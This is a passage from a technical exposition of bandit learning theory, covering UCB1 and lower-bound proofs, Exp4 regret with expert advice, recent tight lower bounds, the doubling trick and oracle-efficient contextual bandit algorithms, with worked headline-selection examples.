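where $\hat\mu_{t-1}(a)$ is the action's average observed loss so far. At the start, the learner takes each action once. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi trace the technique to Lai and Robbins's 1985 paper. The version here is UCB1, with the constants that Seldin uses.

An action's optimistic estimate can be low because its average loss is low or because the learner has rarely tried it. Suppose that by round 1,000 the site has shown politics 800 times, with an average loss of 0.40, and sport 199 times, with an average loss of 0.50. The margins are 0.114 for politics and 0.228 for sport, so the optimistic estimates are 0.286 and 0.272. UCB1 shows sport despite its higher average loss. Each further trial of sport shrinks its margin, so UCB1 soon goes back to politics.

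The proof that this happens only about $(\ln T)/\Delta^2$ times has four steps:

1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of a fixed number of losses is off by more than its margin, in a given direction, with probability at most $1/t^3$. The number of trials depends on earlier losses, so the proof allows for every number from 1 to $t$, which raises the probability to at most $1/t^2$. Summed over all rounds, this is less than 1.65, so such failures are rare however long the game lasts.
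2. In every other round, the best action's optimistic estimate is below its true mean, $\mu^*$. The worse action's optimistic estimate is above its own mean minus twice the margin.
3. The learner therefore takes the worse action only if twice its margin is at least Δ. This requires $N_{t-1}(a)\le 6\ln T/\Delta^2$.
4. Each of these choices costs Δ, so the action adds about $6\ln T/\Delta$ to the pseudo-regret.

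Adding up the worse actions and the rare failures, Seldin obtains

$$\bar R_T\;\le\;\sum_{a:\Delta(a)>0}\frac{6\ln T}{\Delta(a)}+\Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\sum_a\Delta(a).$$

For the two headlines, this bound is about 553 after 10,000 rounds, which is too loose to be useful because choosing each headline by a fair coin toss would give a pseudo-regret of 500. After a million rounds, the bound is about 829, compared with 50,000 for the coin. UCB1 does better than its bound. If each headline's average loss always equalled its mean, UCB1 would show the sport headline about 720 times in the first 10,000 rounds, for a pseudo-regret of about 72.

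Like the Exp3 bound, this guarantee is about the average over many runs. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, UCB's regret is usually close to its average, but it can also be proportional to T, with a probability that shrinks only like a power of T.

### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Lai and Robbins proved that regret on a fixed problem grows at least as fast as log T for any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem, meaning that the number of times it takes worse actions grows more slowly than any positive power of T. A condition like this is necessary because, as Slivkins points out, a rule that always takes the same action has zero regret on every problem where that action is the best.

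For losses of 0 or 1, the bound is

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\bar R_T}{\ln T}\;\ge\;\sum_{a:\Delta(a)>0}\frac{\Delta(a)}{\mathrm{kl}\big(\mu(a),\mu^*\big)},\qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q)=(1-p)\ln\big((1-p)/(1-q)\big)+p\ln(p/q).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence kl(p, q) measures how much evidence a single loss provides, on average, against the hypothesis that the mean is q when it is really p. For sport, kl(0.5, 0.4) is about 0.0204, so one visitor's response provides very little evidence about whether sport is worse than politics.

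This quantity limits how soon the learner can give up on sport. Suppose a second website has the same losses for politics but a mean loss just below 0.4 for sport, so that sport is the better headline. The learner doesn't know which site it is running and can distinguish them only by the responses to sport. After $n$ showings of sport on the first site, the responses are typically about $e^{0.0204n}$ times as likely on the first site as on the second. A learner that gives up on sport after $n$ showings there would therefore do the same on the second site with a probability of at least about $e^{-0.0204n}$, abandoning the better headline. To do well on the second site, it must keep the probability of this mistake down to about 1/T, so $n$ must be at least about $\ln T/0.0204$, or 49 ln T.

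Each of those showings adds 0.1 to the pseudo-regret on the first site, so the pseudo-regret grows at least like 4.9 ln T. This is about 45 for 10,000 rounds and 68 for a million, while $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 141 and 1,414. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million therefore multiplies $\sqrt{KT}$ by 10 but the logarithm by only 1.5.

The Lai–Robbins bound describes how regret grows in the long run, and regret at a particular horizon can be below it. At T = 100, for instance, 4.9 ln T is about 23, but even a site that showed sport to all 100 visitors would have a pseudo-regret of only 10.

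The constant depends on more than the gap. Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments that fail 1% and 11% of the time. The gap is still 0.1, but the constant falls from 4.9 to about 0.59, because the better treatment fails so rarely that a few failures of the other are strong evidence against it. UCB's margins don't reflect this, since they depend only on the number of trials and the range of the losses. The best analysis that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi cite gives UCB's bound a constant of about 1/(2Δ), which is 5 in both examples. That is almost optimal for the headlines but more than eight times the optimal value for the treatments. A variant called KL-UCB computes its margins from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its constant can be made as close as desired to the Lai–Robbins value.

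Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933, also achieves logarithmic regret, though researchers first proved this in 2012. The learner starts with a uniform prior over each action's mean loss and updates it with the data. In each round it draws one mean for each action from the updated distribution and takes the action with the lowest draw. Slivkins notes that the leading constant of one version comes arbitrarily close to the Lai–Robbins value.

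### The √(KT) lower bound

Lai and Robbins fixed the problem and let the horizon grow, whereas the other classic lower bound fixes the horizon first and then uses a problem chosen to be hard for that horizon.

Suppose that K headlines have losses decided by coin tosses. In the "fair game", all K coins are fair, so every headline has a mean loss of 1/2. There are also K "biased games". In each of them one headline has a mean loss of 1/2 − ε, while the others remain at 1/2. The proof shows that every learner does badly in at least one biased game:

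1. **One coin is better by ε.** Whenever the learner takes any other coin in a biased game, its expected loss is higher by ε.
2. **The learner neglects some coin.** In the fair game, the learner's T choices are spread over K coins. At least one coin, $j$, therefore gets at most T/K of them on average.
3. **The learner can't tell whether coin $j$ is biased.** The fair game and the game in which $j$ is better differ only in the losses of $j$. Each trial of $j$ provides evidence of about $2\varepsilon^2$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the total is at most about $2\varepsilon^2T/K$. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two games by at most the square root of half this total, or about $\varepsilon\sqrt{T/K}$. With $\varepsilon=\tfrac14\sqrt{K/T}$, the difference is at most about 1/4.
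4. **The regret is of order εT.** In the fair game, the learner takes coin $j$ in at most 1/K of the rounds on average, which is at most half. In the game where $j$ is better, this share can be higher by about 1/4, so it is at most about 3/4. In at least about a quarter of the rounds, the learner takes a worse coin and loses an extra ε. Its pseudo-regret is therefore at least about $\varepsilon T/4=\sqrt{KT}/16$.

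Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi work through the approximations in a slightly different version of the construction and obtain a lower bound of $\sqrt{KT}/20$.

With ten headlines and 10,000 rounds, ε is about 0.008, and the neglected headline gets at most 1,000 trials on average. The average of 1,000 fair coin tosses typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.016, twice the advantage the learner is trying to detect. Knowing ε would help the learner little, because the proof covers every algorithm, including those designed for this value.

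Constants matter when comparing these numbers with a real system. With ten headlines and 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 316, but the proven lower bound is about 16. The bound establishes how regret must grow, but it predicts the size of that regret poorly.

### A gap that shrinks as the horizon grows

The hard games in this proof consist of independent draws from fixed distributions, so the $\sqrt{KT}$ lower bound also applies to the stochastic setting. Tsallis-INF achieves regret of the same order against every oblivious adversary. The minimax regret therefore grows like $\sqrt{KT}$ in both settings, and in this sense adversarial losses are no harder than random ones.

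The logarithmic bounds apply to a problem whose gap stays fixed as $T$ grows. The proof of the $\sqrt{T}$ lower bound uses a different hard problem for each horizon, with a gap of about $\sqrt{K/T}$, so the two results don't contradict each other.

With two headlines, the difference is easy to calculate for the learner that knows the gap Δ. It can either hold a trial phase or choose a headline by coin toss in every round, which gives a pseudo-regret of ΔT/2. If it uses whichever method has the smaller regret bound, its guarantees are as follows.

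| Gap Δ | Bound for T = 10,000 | Bound for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 52 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 112 | 204 |
| 0.038 | 190 | 436 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1,121 |
| 0.0038 | 19 | 1,900 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 500 |

With a gap of 0.1, the bound less than doubles when the horizon becomes 100 times longer. But the worst gap, the one that gives the largest bound, shrinks from about 0.038 to about 0.0038, and the bound there rises tenfold, from 190 to 1,900. A large gap causes little regret because the learner soon detects it, and a tiny gap causes little because the wrong headline is almost as good as the best one. The worst gap lies between them, at about $3.8/\sqrt T$, where the bound is about $1.9\sqrt T$.

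A bound that depends on the gaps is called instance-dependent, while a worst-case bound holds for all gaps. Slivkins derives a worst-case bound for UCB from its logarithmic one. For any threshold ε, actions with gaps below ε add at most εT to the regret in total, however often the learner takes them. Each of the other actions adds at most the order of (ln T)/ε, so together they add at most the order of K(ln T)/ε. The two amounts balance when ε is about $\sqrt{K(\ln T)/T}$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$. A modified algorithm called MOSS removes the extra logarithm, giving regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

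A logarithmic guarantee is therefore useful only when T is large compared with 1/Δ². If two headlines have click rates that differ by a tenth of a percentage point, 1/Δ² is a million. A site with 10,000 visitors can't expect to find out which headline is better, though it would also gain little from knowing.

### How an adversary defeats UCB

Although the minimax rates agree, an algorithm that works well on random losses can fail completely against an adversary. UCB uses past averages to predict future losses. In the stochastic setting, a few dozen trials of a much worse action are enough to justify taking it only rarely from then on. Adversarial losses have no fixed mean to estimate, so an action's lead in observed average loss, however large, can disappear later or reflect only the rounds in which the learner happened to sample each action.

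UCB1 is deterministic, so an adversary can predict when it will show each headline. Suppose politics has a loss of 1/2 in every round, and sport has a loss of 1 in the rounds when UCB1 will show it and 0 in all others. In 10,000 rounds, UCB1 shows sport about 48 times, with a loss of 1 each time, and politics in the other rounds, so its total loss is about 5,024. A site that always showed sport would have had a total loss of about 48 on the same losses. UCB1's regret is therefore nearly 5,000, and on sequences built in this way it grows in proportion to T.

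Exp3 is safe from this attack because it randomises, but its standard regret guarantee stays at order √T even when the losses are random and the gap is large. Some later algorithms achieve both rates. Seldin describes UCB1 as fairly robust unless the loss sequence exploits knowledge of the algorithm.

### Comparing the learner with the luckiest action

The rates also differ because the bounds use different comparators. The logarithmic bounds are for pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the action that is best in expectation, whereas adversarial bounds compare it with the best action in hindsight, which may have come out ahead by chance.

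When independent fair coins decide the losses, every learner's pseudo-regret is 0, but its expected regret is not. To calculate it for two headlines, let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the headlines' total losses. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them. On average, half the sum is T/2, which is also the learner's expected loss whatever it does. The expected regret is therefore

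$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|S_1-S_2|\;\approx\;\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{T}{\pi}}\;\approx\;0.28\sqrt T.$$

The approximation holds because $S_1-S_2$ has mean 0 and variance T/2, and is close to normal for large T. The expected regret is about 28 for 10,000 rounds and 282 for a million, even with full information.

An oblivious adversary can force at least this much regret without tossing any coins. If a learner's regret averages $0.28\sqrt T$ over all sequences of tosses, it must be at least that high on some sequence, and the adversary can choose that one.

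No headline here is better than the others, so this regret comes entirely from choosing the comparator after the tosses. In the $\sqrt{KT}$ proof, by contrast, the regret arose because one headline was better and the learner failed to find it.

Luck matters only when the best actions are tied or nearly tied. If politics has a mean loss of 0.4 and sport has a mean loss of 0.5, sport's total loss after 10,000 rounds is on average 1,000 higher. If the two headlines' losses are independent of each other, this difference has a standard deviation of only about 70, so politics is almost certain to be the best headline in hindsight too. Expected regret then exceeds pseudo-regret by less than one unit of loss at any horizon. But a guarantee for expected regret must also cover ties, which is why Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi say that one cannot in general hope for a bound better than order √T.

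### When the learner sees every loss

With full information and a fixed gap, pseudo-regret does not even grow logarithmically, because follow the leader keeps it below a constant.

Suppose again that the mean losses are 0.4 and 0.5, but that the site now learns how each visitor would have responded to both headlines. After $t$ rounds, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that sport is in the lead to $e^{-t\Delta^2/2}$. Showing sport costs Δ each time, so the total pseudo-regret is at most

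$$\Delta\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}e^{-t\Delta^2/2}=\frac{\Delta}{1-e^{-\Delta^2/2}}\;\approx\;\frac2\Delta.$$

For a gap of 0.1, this is about 20, whether the site has 10,000 visitors or 10 billion.

The logarithm in the bandit problem therefore arises because the learner must take an action to observe that action's loss. With full information, the learner finds out more about sport in every round, even while it shows politics. With bandit feedback, it has to show sport to find out anything about it, which adds 0.1 to its pseudo-regret each time. Seldin separates this effect from the scarcity of data by considering a learner that sees only one loss per round but may choose which, regardless of the action it takes. This learner's pseudo-regret also stays bounded as T grows, so the scarcity of data does not produce the logarithm.

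In another of Seldin's exercises, the growth rate of the pseudo-regret depends on which of two products is better. A shop has an established product that sells half the time and a new product whose chance of selling is unknown. In each round it can offer only one of them. If the new product is better, a suitable algorithm has bounded pseudo-regret, because the shop can keep testing the new product without adding to the pseudo-regret. If the new product is worse, each test adds to the pseudo-regret, which grows like log T.

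In the worst case, regret again grows like √T, even with full information. When K and T are large, the luckiest of K fair coins finishes about $\sqrt{\tfrac12T\ln K}$ below its expected total loss, or $\sqrt{(\ln K)/(2T)}$ per round. If one headline's real advantage per round is smaller than this, the learner can't reliably distinguish it from headlines that have merely been lucky. A learner that misses an advantage of about that size for much of the game has pseudo-regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$. Hedge's bound is of the same order, so the worst case is again no harder with an adversary than with random losses.

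## How do the horizon and the number of policies enter the bounds?

Hedge and Exp3 compete with the best single action. A website could compete with the best policy by treating each policy as an action in Exp3, but with $N$ policies the regret bound would be $\sqrt{2NT\ln N}$. For a million policies and a million rounds, this bound is more than 5 million, although the learner can't lose more than a million in total.

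The Exp4 algorithm lowers the bound to $\sqrt{2KT\ln N}$, which is about 16,600 with ten headlines. Policies that recommend the same headline to a visitor have the same loss in that round, so the learner can use one observed loss to update all of them.

### Exp4

Auer and colleagues introduced Exp4 alongside Exp3. The learner keeps a weight for each policy, and round t runs like this:

1. The learner sees the context $x_t$ and works out which action each policy recommends.
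2. It gives each policy $\pi$ a probability $q_t(\pi)$ proportional to $e^{-\eta\hat L_{t-1}(\pi)}$, where $\hat L_{t-1}(\pi)$ is the policy's estimated total loss so far.
3. For each action $a$, it adds up the probabilities of the policies that recommend $a$. The sum is $p_t(a)$.
4. It draws an action $a_t$ from these probabilities and suffers the loss $\ell_t(a_t)$.
5. It divides this loss by $p_t(a_t)$ to estimate the loss of $a_t$, as in Exp3.
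6. It adds the estimate for $a_t$ to the total of every policy that recommended $a_t$.

Suppose the nine policies for two kinds of device and three headlines start with equal weights, the first visitor is on a phone, and $\eta=\ln2$. If the site shows politics and the visitor doesn't click, the three policies that recommend politics for phones lose weight, and the probability of politics for the next phone visitor falls from 1/3 to 1/17, as in the Exp3 example. For desktop visitors, all three headlines still have a probability of 1/3, because each of the three penalised policies recommends a different headline for desktops.

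The regret bound follows from the proof for Exp3, with policies in place of actions. Write $\hat y_t(\pi)=\hat\ell_t(\pi(x_t))$ for the estimated loss of policy $\pi$ in round t. For any fixed policy $\pi^*$, the total-weight argument gives

$$\sum_t\Big(\sum_\pi q_t(\pi)\hat y_t(\pi)-\hat y_t(\pi^*)\Big)\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac\eta2\sum_t\sum_\pi q_t(\pi)\,\hat y_t(\pi)^2.$$

After averaging over the learner's draws, the left-hand side is the expected regret against $\pi^*$. The last sum has N terms per round, but policies that recommend the same action have the same estimated loss. Grouping them by action turns the sum into

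$$\sum_\pi q_t(\pi)\,\hat y_t(\pi)^2=\sum_a p_t(a)\,\hat\ell_t(a)^2,$$

and the average of the right-hand side is at most K, as it was for Exp3. The regret is therefore at most $\ln N/\eta+\eta KT/2$. With $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln N/(KT)}$, this becomes

$$\bar R_T\;\le\;\sqrt{2KT\ln N}.$$

Kale (2013), in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice*, obtains the same bound as a special case of a more general result.

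This proof works however the contexts are generated. They enter only through the recommendations $\pi(x_t)$, which need only be fixed before the learner's draw. Visitors may arrive at random, in waves, or in an order chosen by someone who knows the algorithm. The learner doesn't have to see the context if experts tell it what they recommend. This generality depends on the class being finite, because some infinite classes are learnable when the contexts are random but not when an adversary picks them.

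The logarithm of N roughly measures how many separate choices go into picking a policy from the class. If there are S possible contexts and the class contains every policy, then $N=K^S$ and $\ln N=S\ln K$, so Exp4's bound is $\sqrt{2KTS\ln K}$. A site that ran a separate copy of Exp3 for each context, with T/S rounds each, would have the same bound. Exp4's bound is smaller when the class contains fewer policies. With 1,000 types of visitor and ten headlines, there are $10^{1000}$ policies, and the bound for a million rounds is about 215,000. If an editor picks out a million promising policies beforehand, the bound is about 16,600.

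### Finding the exact rate

Exp4's bound can't be the exact rate for every K and N. If there is one policy for each of the K headlines, and it always recommends that headline, the problem is the ordinary bandit problem. The minimax regret is then of order $\sqrt{KT}$, whereas Exp4's bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$.

Kale removed the extra factor while solving an open problem about a learner that can consult only some of its experts in each round. The algorithm replaces exponential weights with a rule called PolyINF, under which a policy's probability falls like a power of its estimated loss. When the learner can consult every expert and N is at least K, the bound is

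$$4\sqrt{KT\ln(8N/K)}.$$

When the number of policies N equals the number of actions K, the logarithm is ln 8, so the bound is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. The rate becomes $\sqrt{KT\ln(N/K)}$ once N is at least a few times larger than K.

Kale's bound improves the rate, but Exp4's bound is often smaller in practice. For ten headlines, a million policies and a million rounds, Kale's bound is about 46,600, nearly three times Exp4's. Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice*, give a short proof of a similar bound, $2\sqrt{eKT(2+\ln(N/K))}$, which is about 38,300 here.

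Lower bounds took longer to catch up. For years the best one was of order $\sqrt{KT}+\sqrt{T\ln N}$. The first term comes from the bandit problem without policies and the second from the full-information problem. In 2016 Yevgeny Seldin and Gábor Lugosi raised the lower bound to order

$$\sqrt{KT\,\frac{\ln N}{\ln K}}.$$

Their hard problem, which Seldin also describes, combines ln N/ln K independent bandit games. Each game has its own best action, and one policy recommends each possible combination of best actions. With ten actions and a million policies, there are six games. Each lasts T/6 rounds and forces regret of order $\sqrt{KT/6}$, so the total regret is of order $\sqrt{6KT}$.

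Seldin and Lugosi conjectured that their lower bound was the exact rate. Kale's upper bound is larger by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{\ln K}$, which is small in most applications. If there are K² policies, ln N/ln K is 2 for every K, so the conjecture implied that competing with K² policies is no harder, up to a constant, than competing with K actions. Under Kale's rate, the regret would be larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln K}$.

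Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved a lower bound that matched Kale's rate, but only for learners that must pick an expert before seeing any of the round's advice. Exp4 can work under this restriction, since drawing a policy from $q_t$ and following it gives the same action probabilities. But it rules out other strategies, such as comparing the experts' recommendations and following a majority. Shinji Ito independently proved the same lower bound for learners whose choice of action doesn't depend on the current round's advice.

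Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) removed the restriction in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*. They proved that every learner has worst-case regret of at least order $\sqrt{KT\ln(N/K)}$, which refuted the conjecture and showed that Kale's rate is exact.

### Batches of experts and a hidden special batch

Chase and colleagues divide the K actions into pairs and assign a batch of experts to each pair. With ten actions and a million experts, there are five batches of about 200,000 experts each. (The full proof also has one dummy expert and one dummy action.) Each expert recommends only actions from the pair assigned to its batch. In every round, one action in each pair has a loss of 0 and the other has a loss of 1.

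In an ordinary batch, every expert is right half the time. One batch may be special because it contains a hidden expert that is right with probability 1/2 + ε. The proof then has four steps:

1. **The learner has to find the special batch.** Whenever it takes an action from another batch, its expected loss is higher by ε than the hidden expert's. If it does this for most of the game, its regret is of order εT.
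2. **Testing one batch takes about (ln n)/ε² rounds, where n is the number of experts in it.** When the learner takes either action in a pair, it can infer the loss of the other, so within a batch it has full information. It still can't tell quickly whether the batch is special, because some of the n ordinary experts will have good records by luck. After m rounds, the luckiest of them has typically been right about $\sqrt{\tfrac12m\ln n}$ times more than average. The hidden expert's advantage, εm, overtakes this only after about $(\ln n)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds.
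3. **The learner has to test the batches one by one.** Results from one batch provide no information about another, so the search takes about K/2 times as long as a single test.
4. **The adversary makes ε so small that the search lasts longer than the game.** This happens when ε is of order $\sqrt{K\ln(N/K)/T}$. The regret, which is of order εT, is then of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(N/K)}$.

With 200,000 experts in a batch and ε = 0.01, step 2 gives about 61,000 rounds for one batch, or 305,000 for all five. If ε were about 0.0055, searching all five batches would take all of a million-round game, and a learner that never found the special batch would have a regret of about 5,500.

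Step 3 is the difficult one for an unrestricted learner, because it sees the advice of every batch in every round, including those it isn't testing. The adversary therefore redraws a batch's advice only after the learner takes one of that batch's actions. This keeps the tests independent but requires an adaptive adversary. Chase and colleagues conjecture that an oblivious adversary can force the same regret. Until someone proves this, the best lower bound for an unrestricted learner against an oblivious adversary is Seldin and Lugosi's.

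The theorem requires at least 2K policies and at least $K\ln(N/K)$ rounds. Its constant is so small that, for ten actions, a million policies and a million rounds, the regret it guarantees is less than 0.1, compared with 5,500 in the informal calculation. The proof establishes how regret grows with K, T and N, but it is almost no help in estimating the size of the regret in a particular application.

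### How many rounds does a policy class need?

The table gives the exact rate for ten actions, without its constant. The last column is the number of rounds $T$ at which $\sqrt{KT\ln(N/K)}/T$ falls to 0.01.

| Policies N | √(KT ln(N/K)) for T = 1,000,000 | Per round | Rounds needed for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 6,800 | 0.007 | 460,000 |
| 10⁶ | 10,700 | 0.011 | 1.2 million |
| 10¹² | 15,900 | 0.016 | 2.5 million |
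| 10²⁴ | 23,000 | 0.023 | 5.3 million |

Increasing the number of policies from a million to a trillion raises the regret by only 48%. The number of actions matters much more. With a million policies, going from ten headlines to 100 raises the regret from 10,700 to 30,300.

To bring the average regret per round down to ε, the learner needs about

$$T\approx\frac{K\ln(N/K)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. Halving ε therefore requires four times as many rounds, while squaring the number of policies only about doubles the requirement. Exp4's explicit bound replaces $K\ln(N/K)$ with $2K\ln N$, which gives 2.8 million rounds for a million policies and ε = 0.01. With full information, Hedge's bound needs only $\ln N/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, or about 69,000.

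These numbers seem manageable for a handwritten list of policies, but a modern machine-learning model belongs to a far larger class. Suppose each policy is a neural network with a billion 32-bit parameters. There are $2^{32\times10^9}$ possible settings of the parameters, so ln N is about $2.2\times10^{10}$. For ten actions, K ln N is about $2\times10^{11}$. Until the number of rounds exceeds this figure, the bound is larger than T and therefore uninformative. A site with a million visitors a day would take about 600 years to reach that many rounds, and 100 times as long to bring the bound on average regret down to 0.1.

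A learner may still do well with such a class. Many parameter settings produce the same or nearly the same policy, so N is much larger than the number of meaningfully different policies. The lower bound also applies only to the hardest set of N policies, in which the experts' losses are unrelated until the adversary favours one of them.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a bound that is smaller when the policies tend to agree. If every policy recommends a single action, the measure of disagreement in a round is the number of different actions recommended, minus 1. Let $\bar C$ be its average over all rounds. When $\bar C$ is at least 1, the bound is of order $\sqrt{\bar CT(1+\ln(N/\bar C))}$, plus a term of order $\ln N$. When $\bar C$ is below 1, $\ln N$ replaces $\ln(N/\bar C)$.

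For example, suppose a million policies for choosing among ten headlines all agree on 99% of visitors. Then $\bar C$ is at most 0.09, which suggests regret of about 1,200 in a million rounds instead of 10,700. The proven bound doesn't guarantee this reduction at that horizon because its leading constant is about 100.

### A richer class or a smaller regret

A larger class may contain a better policy, but the learner takes longer to find it. Suppose a site with ten headlines can choose between two classes of policies. The best of 1,000 simple policies loses 0.30 per round, and the best of 10¹² detailed policies loses 0.29. Adding Exp4's regret bound to the best policy's total loss gives the following guarantees for the learner's total loss.

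| Rounds | Simple class: best policy + regret bound | Detailed class: best policy + regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 + 11,800 = 311,800 | 290,000 + 23,500 = 313,500 |
| 4,000,000 | 1,200,000 + 23,500 = 1,223,500 | 1,160,000 + 47,000 = 1,207,000 |

The detailed class has the better guarantee after about 1.4 million rounds, because its advantage of 0.01 per round adds up in proportion to T, while the difference in regret grows only like √T.

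The site won't normally know these losses in advance, so it can't tell which class to use. It can hedge by running Exp4 on both classes together and giving the simple policies a larger share of the starting weight. The proof has the term $\ln N/\eta$ because each policy starts with a share of $1/N$. For a policy that starts with a share $w$, the term becomes $\ln(1/w)/\eta$.

For instance, the site could divide half of the starting weight equally among the 1,000 simple policies and the other half among the detailed ones. If it tunes the learning rate for the simple class, its regret bound after a million rounds is about 12,300 against the best simple policy and 29,100 against the best detailed one. With a separate algorithm for each class, the bounds would be 11,800 and 23,500. Combining the classes therefore raises the bound only slightly if a simple policy is good enough.

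### When the horizon is unknown

Exp4's learning rate depends on the horizon T, but a website seldom knows how many visitors it will have. The doubling trick is a simple remedy. The learner runs Exp4 for one round, then restarts it for two rounds, four, eight, and so on, using the best learning rate for each phase's length.

If the regret bound for a known horizon is $c\sqrt T$, a phase of $2^m$ rounds adds at most $c\sqrt{2^m}$. The best policy overall may not be the best in each phase, but this only makes the benchmark easier to match, so the total regret is at most the sum over the phases. When the game ends in the phase of $2^M$ rounds, T is at least $2^M$, and the sum is at most

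$$c\sum_{m=0}^{M}\sqrt{2^m}\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt2-1}\,c\,\sqrt{2^M}\;\le\;3.42\,c\sqrt T.$$

Not knowing the horizon therefore multiplies the bound by a factor of at most about 3.4, and the bound still grows like √T. The factor is smaller if the game ends late in a phase. For example, a game of a million rounds ends near the end of the 20th phase. With ten actions and a million policies, its bound is about 41,000, compared with 16,600 when the horizon is known.

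The drawback is that the learner discards everything it has learned each time it restarts. When it restarts after 524,287 rounds, it gives policies with terrible records the same weight as all the others.

The learner can avoid restarts by lowering its learning rate as the game goes on. In round t it uses $\eta_t=\sqrt{\ln N/(Kt)}$ and recomputes all the weights from the estimated total losses. The fixed-rate bound $\ln N/\eta+\eta KT/2$ then becomes

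$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta_T}+\frac K2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\;\le\;2\sqrt{KT\ln N}.$$

This is only $\sqrt2$ times the bound for a known horizon, or about 23,500 in the same example. The doubling trick is still useful because it works for any algorithm with a suitable bound, including ones that are hard to analyse with a changing learning rate. It can also handle unknown quantities other than the horizon. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use it to adapt to the average disagreement between the experts, restarting the algorithm whenever the disagreement is much larger than the current estimate.

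### Searching a large class with an oracle

Although ln N grows slowly, Exp4 has to store and update N weights. At eight bytes each, the weights alone would take 8 terabytes for 10¹² policies, and no computer could store them for the class of neural networks.

*Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) describes a faster implementation whose running time per round depends on the size of the largest group of experts that recommend the same action. With N experts and K actions, the largest group contains at least N/K experts, so this saves at most a factor of K.

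Another approach uses an optimization oracle, a subroutine that finds the policy with the lowest total loss on recorded data. Software for training classifiers does approximately this, even for enormous policy classes, without listing every policy. Earlier algorithms used such oracles to reach the optimal rate when both the contexts and the losses are random, as Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues recount in *Improved Regret Bounds for Oracle-Based Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (2016). Adversarial losses are harder because the adversary can exploit a learner that simply follows the oracle's answer, a strategy called following the leader.

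The usual remedy is to add random noise to the recorded losses before calling the oracle. The learner then occasionally switches policies, and the adversary can't predict which one it will use. The noise has to affect policies that will disagree on future visitors, so it should be attached to contexts that resemble future ones. Most of this research therefore assumes that contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, while an adversary picks the losses.

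In 2016, Alexander Rakhlin and Karthik Sridharan obtained regret of order $T^{3/4}$ in this setting. Syrgkanis and colleagues reduced the exponent to 2/3 later that year. In each round, their learner simulates the rest of the game by drawing future contexts and giving them random losses.

The exponent of 2/3 comes from balancing two sources of regret. The learner takes every action with probability at least 1/L, which adds at most KT/L to its loss. This minimum probability keeps the importance-weighted estimates below L, but noise strong enough to hide estimates of that size adds regret of order $\sqrt{KTL\ln N}$. The two balance when L is about $(KT/\ln N)^{1/3}$. With ten actions, a million policies and a million rounds, L is about 90, so the learner picks an action uniformly at random in about 11% of rounds.

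Kiarash Banihashem and colleagues improved the dependence on K in 2023. Buzaglo and Hazan (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, then removed the need to sample extra contexts. Their learner puts Gaussian noise on the contexts it has seen. They allow an adaptive adversary that sees each context before setting the losses. With full information and two actions, their regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ up to a factor of $\ln^2T$. With bandit feedback, their learner chooses actions uniformly at random in some rounds and learns only from those rounds, which returns the exponent of $T$ to 2/3.

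Banihashem and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits*, reached an exponent of 1/2 in November 2026. They prove a regret bound of order

$$\sqrt{KT\ln(2N)}\;\ln(2KT),$$

which matches Exp4's bound except for the logarithmic factor. The contexts must be independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the learner must be able to draw extra samples from it. The adversary has to fix all its losses before play, though each round's losses may depend on the context in any way.

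The main idea is to vary the amount of noise. An action that the learner rarely takes in some context can have a very large estimated loss there, and only strong noise can hide it. Weaker noise is enough elsewhere. In each round, the algorithm draws a random sample of contexts and adds noise to every action in each of them, with a separate scale for each context-action pair. It chooses the scales by solving a convex optimization problem based on past observations.

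The proof bounds the effect of a new loss estimate by measuring how much information the choice of winning policy gives about the noise. There are only $N$ possible winners, so this information is at most $\ln N$ in total, and at most $(\ln N)/n$ for a typical one of the about $n$ sampled contexts. A larger sample therefore makes the learner's choices more stable but also adds more noise. Balancing these two effects gives the $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

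The table compares the results, leaving out constants and factors of log T. The last column is for ten actions, a million policies and a million rounds.

| Algorithm | Order of regret | Needs extra contexts? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhlin and Sridharan | $T^{3/4}K^{1/2}(\ln N)^{1/4}$ | Yes | 193,000 |
| Syrgkanis and colleagues | $(KT)^{2/3}(\ln N)^{1/3}$ | Yes | 111,000 |
| Banihashem and colleagues (2023) | $T^{2/3}(K\ln N)^{1/3}$ | Yes | 52,000 |
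| Buzaglo and Hazan | $(KT)^{2/3}(\ln N)^{1/3}$ | No | 111,000 |
| Banihashem and Hajiaghayi | $\sqrt{KT\ln N}$ | Yes | 11,800 |

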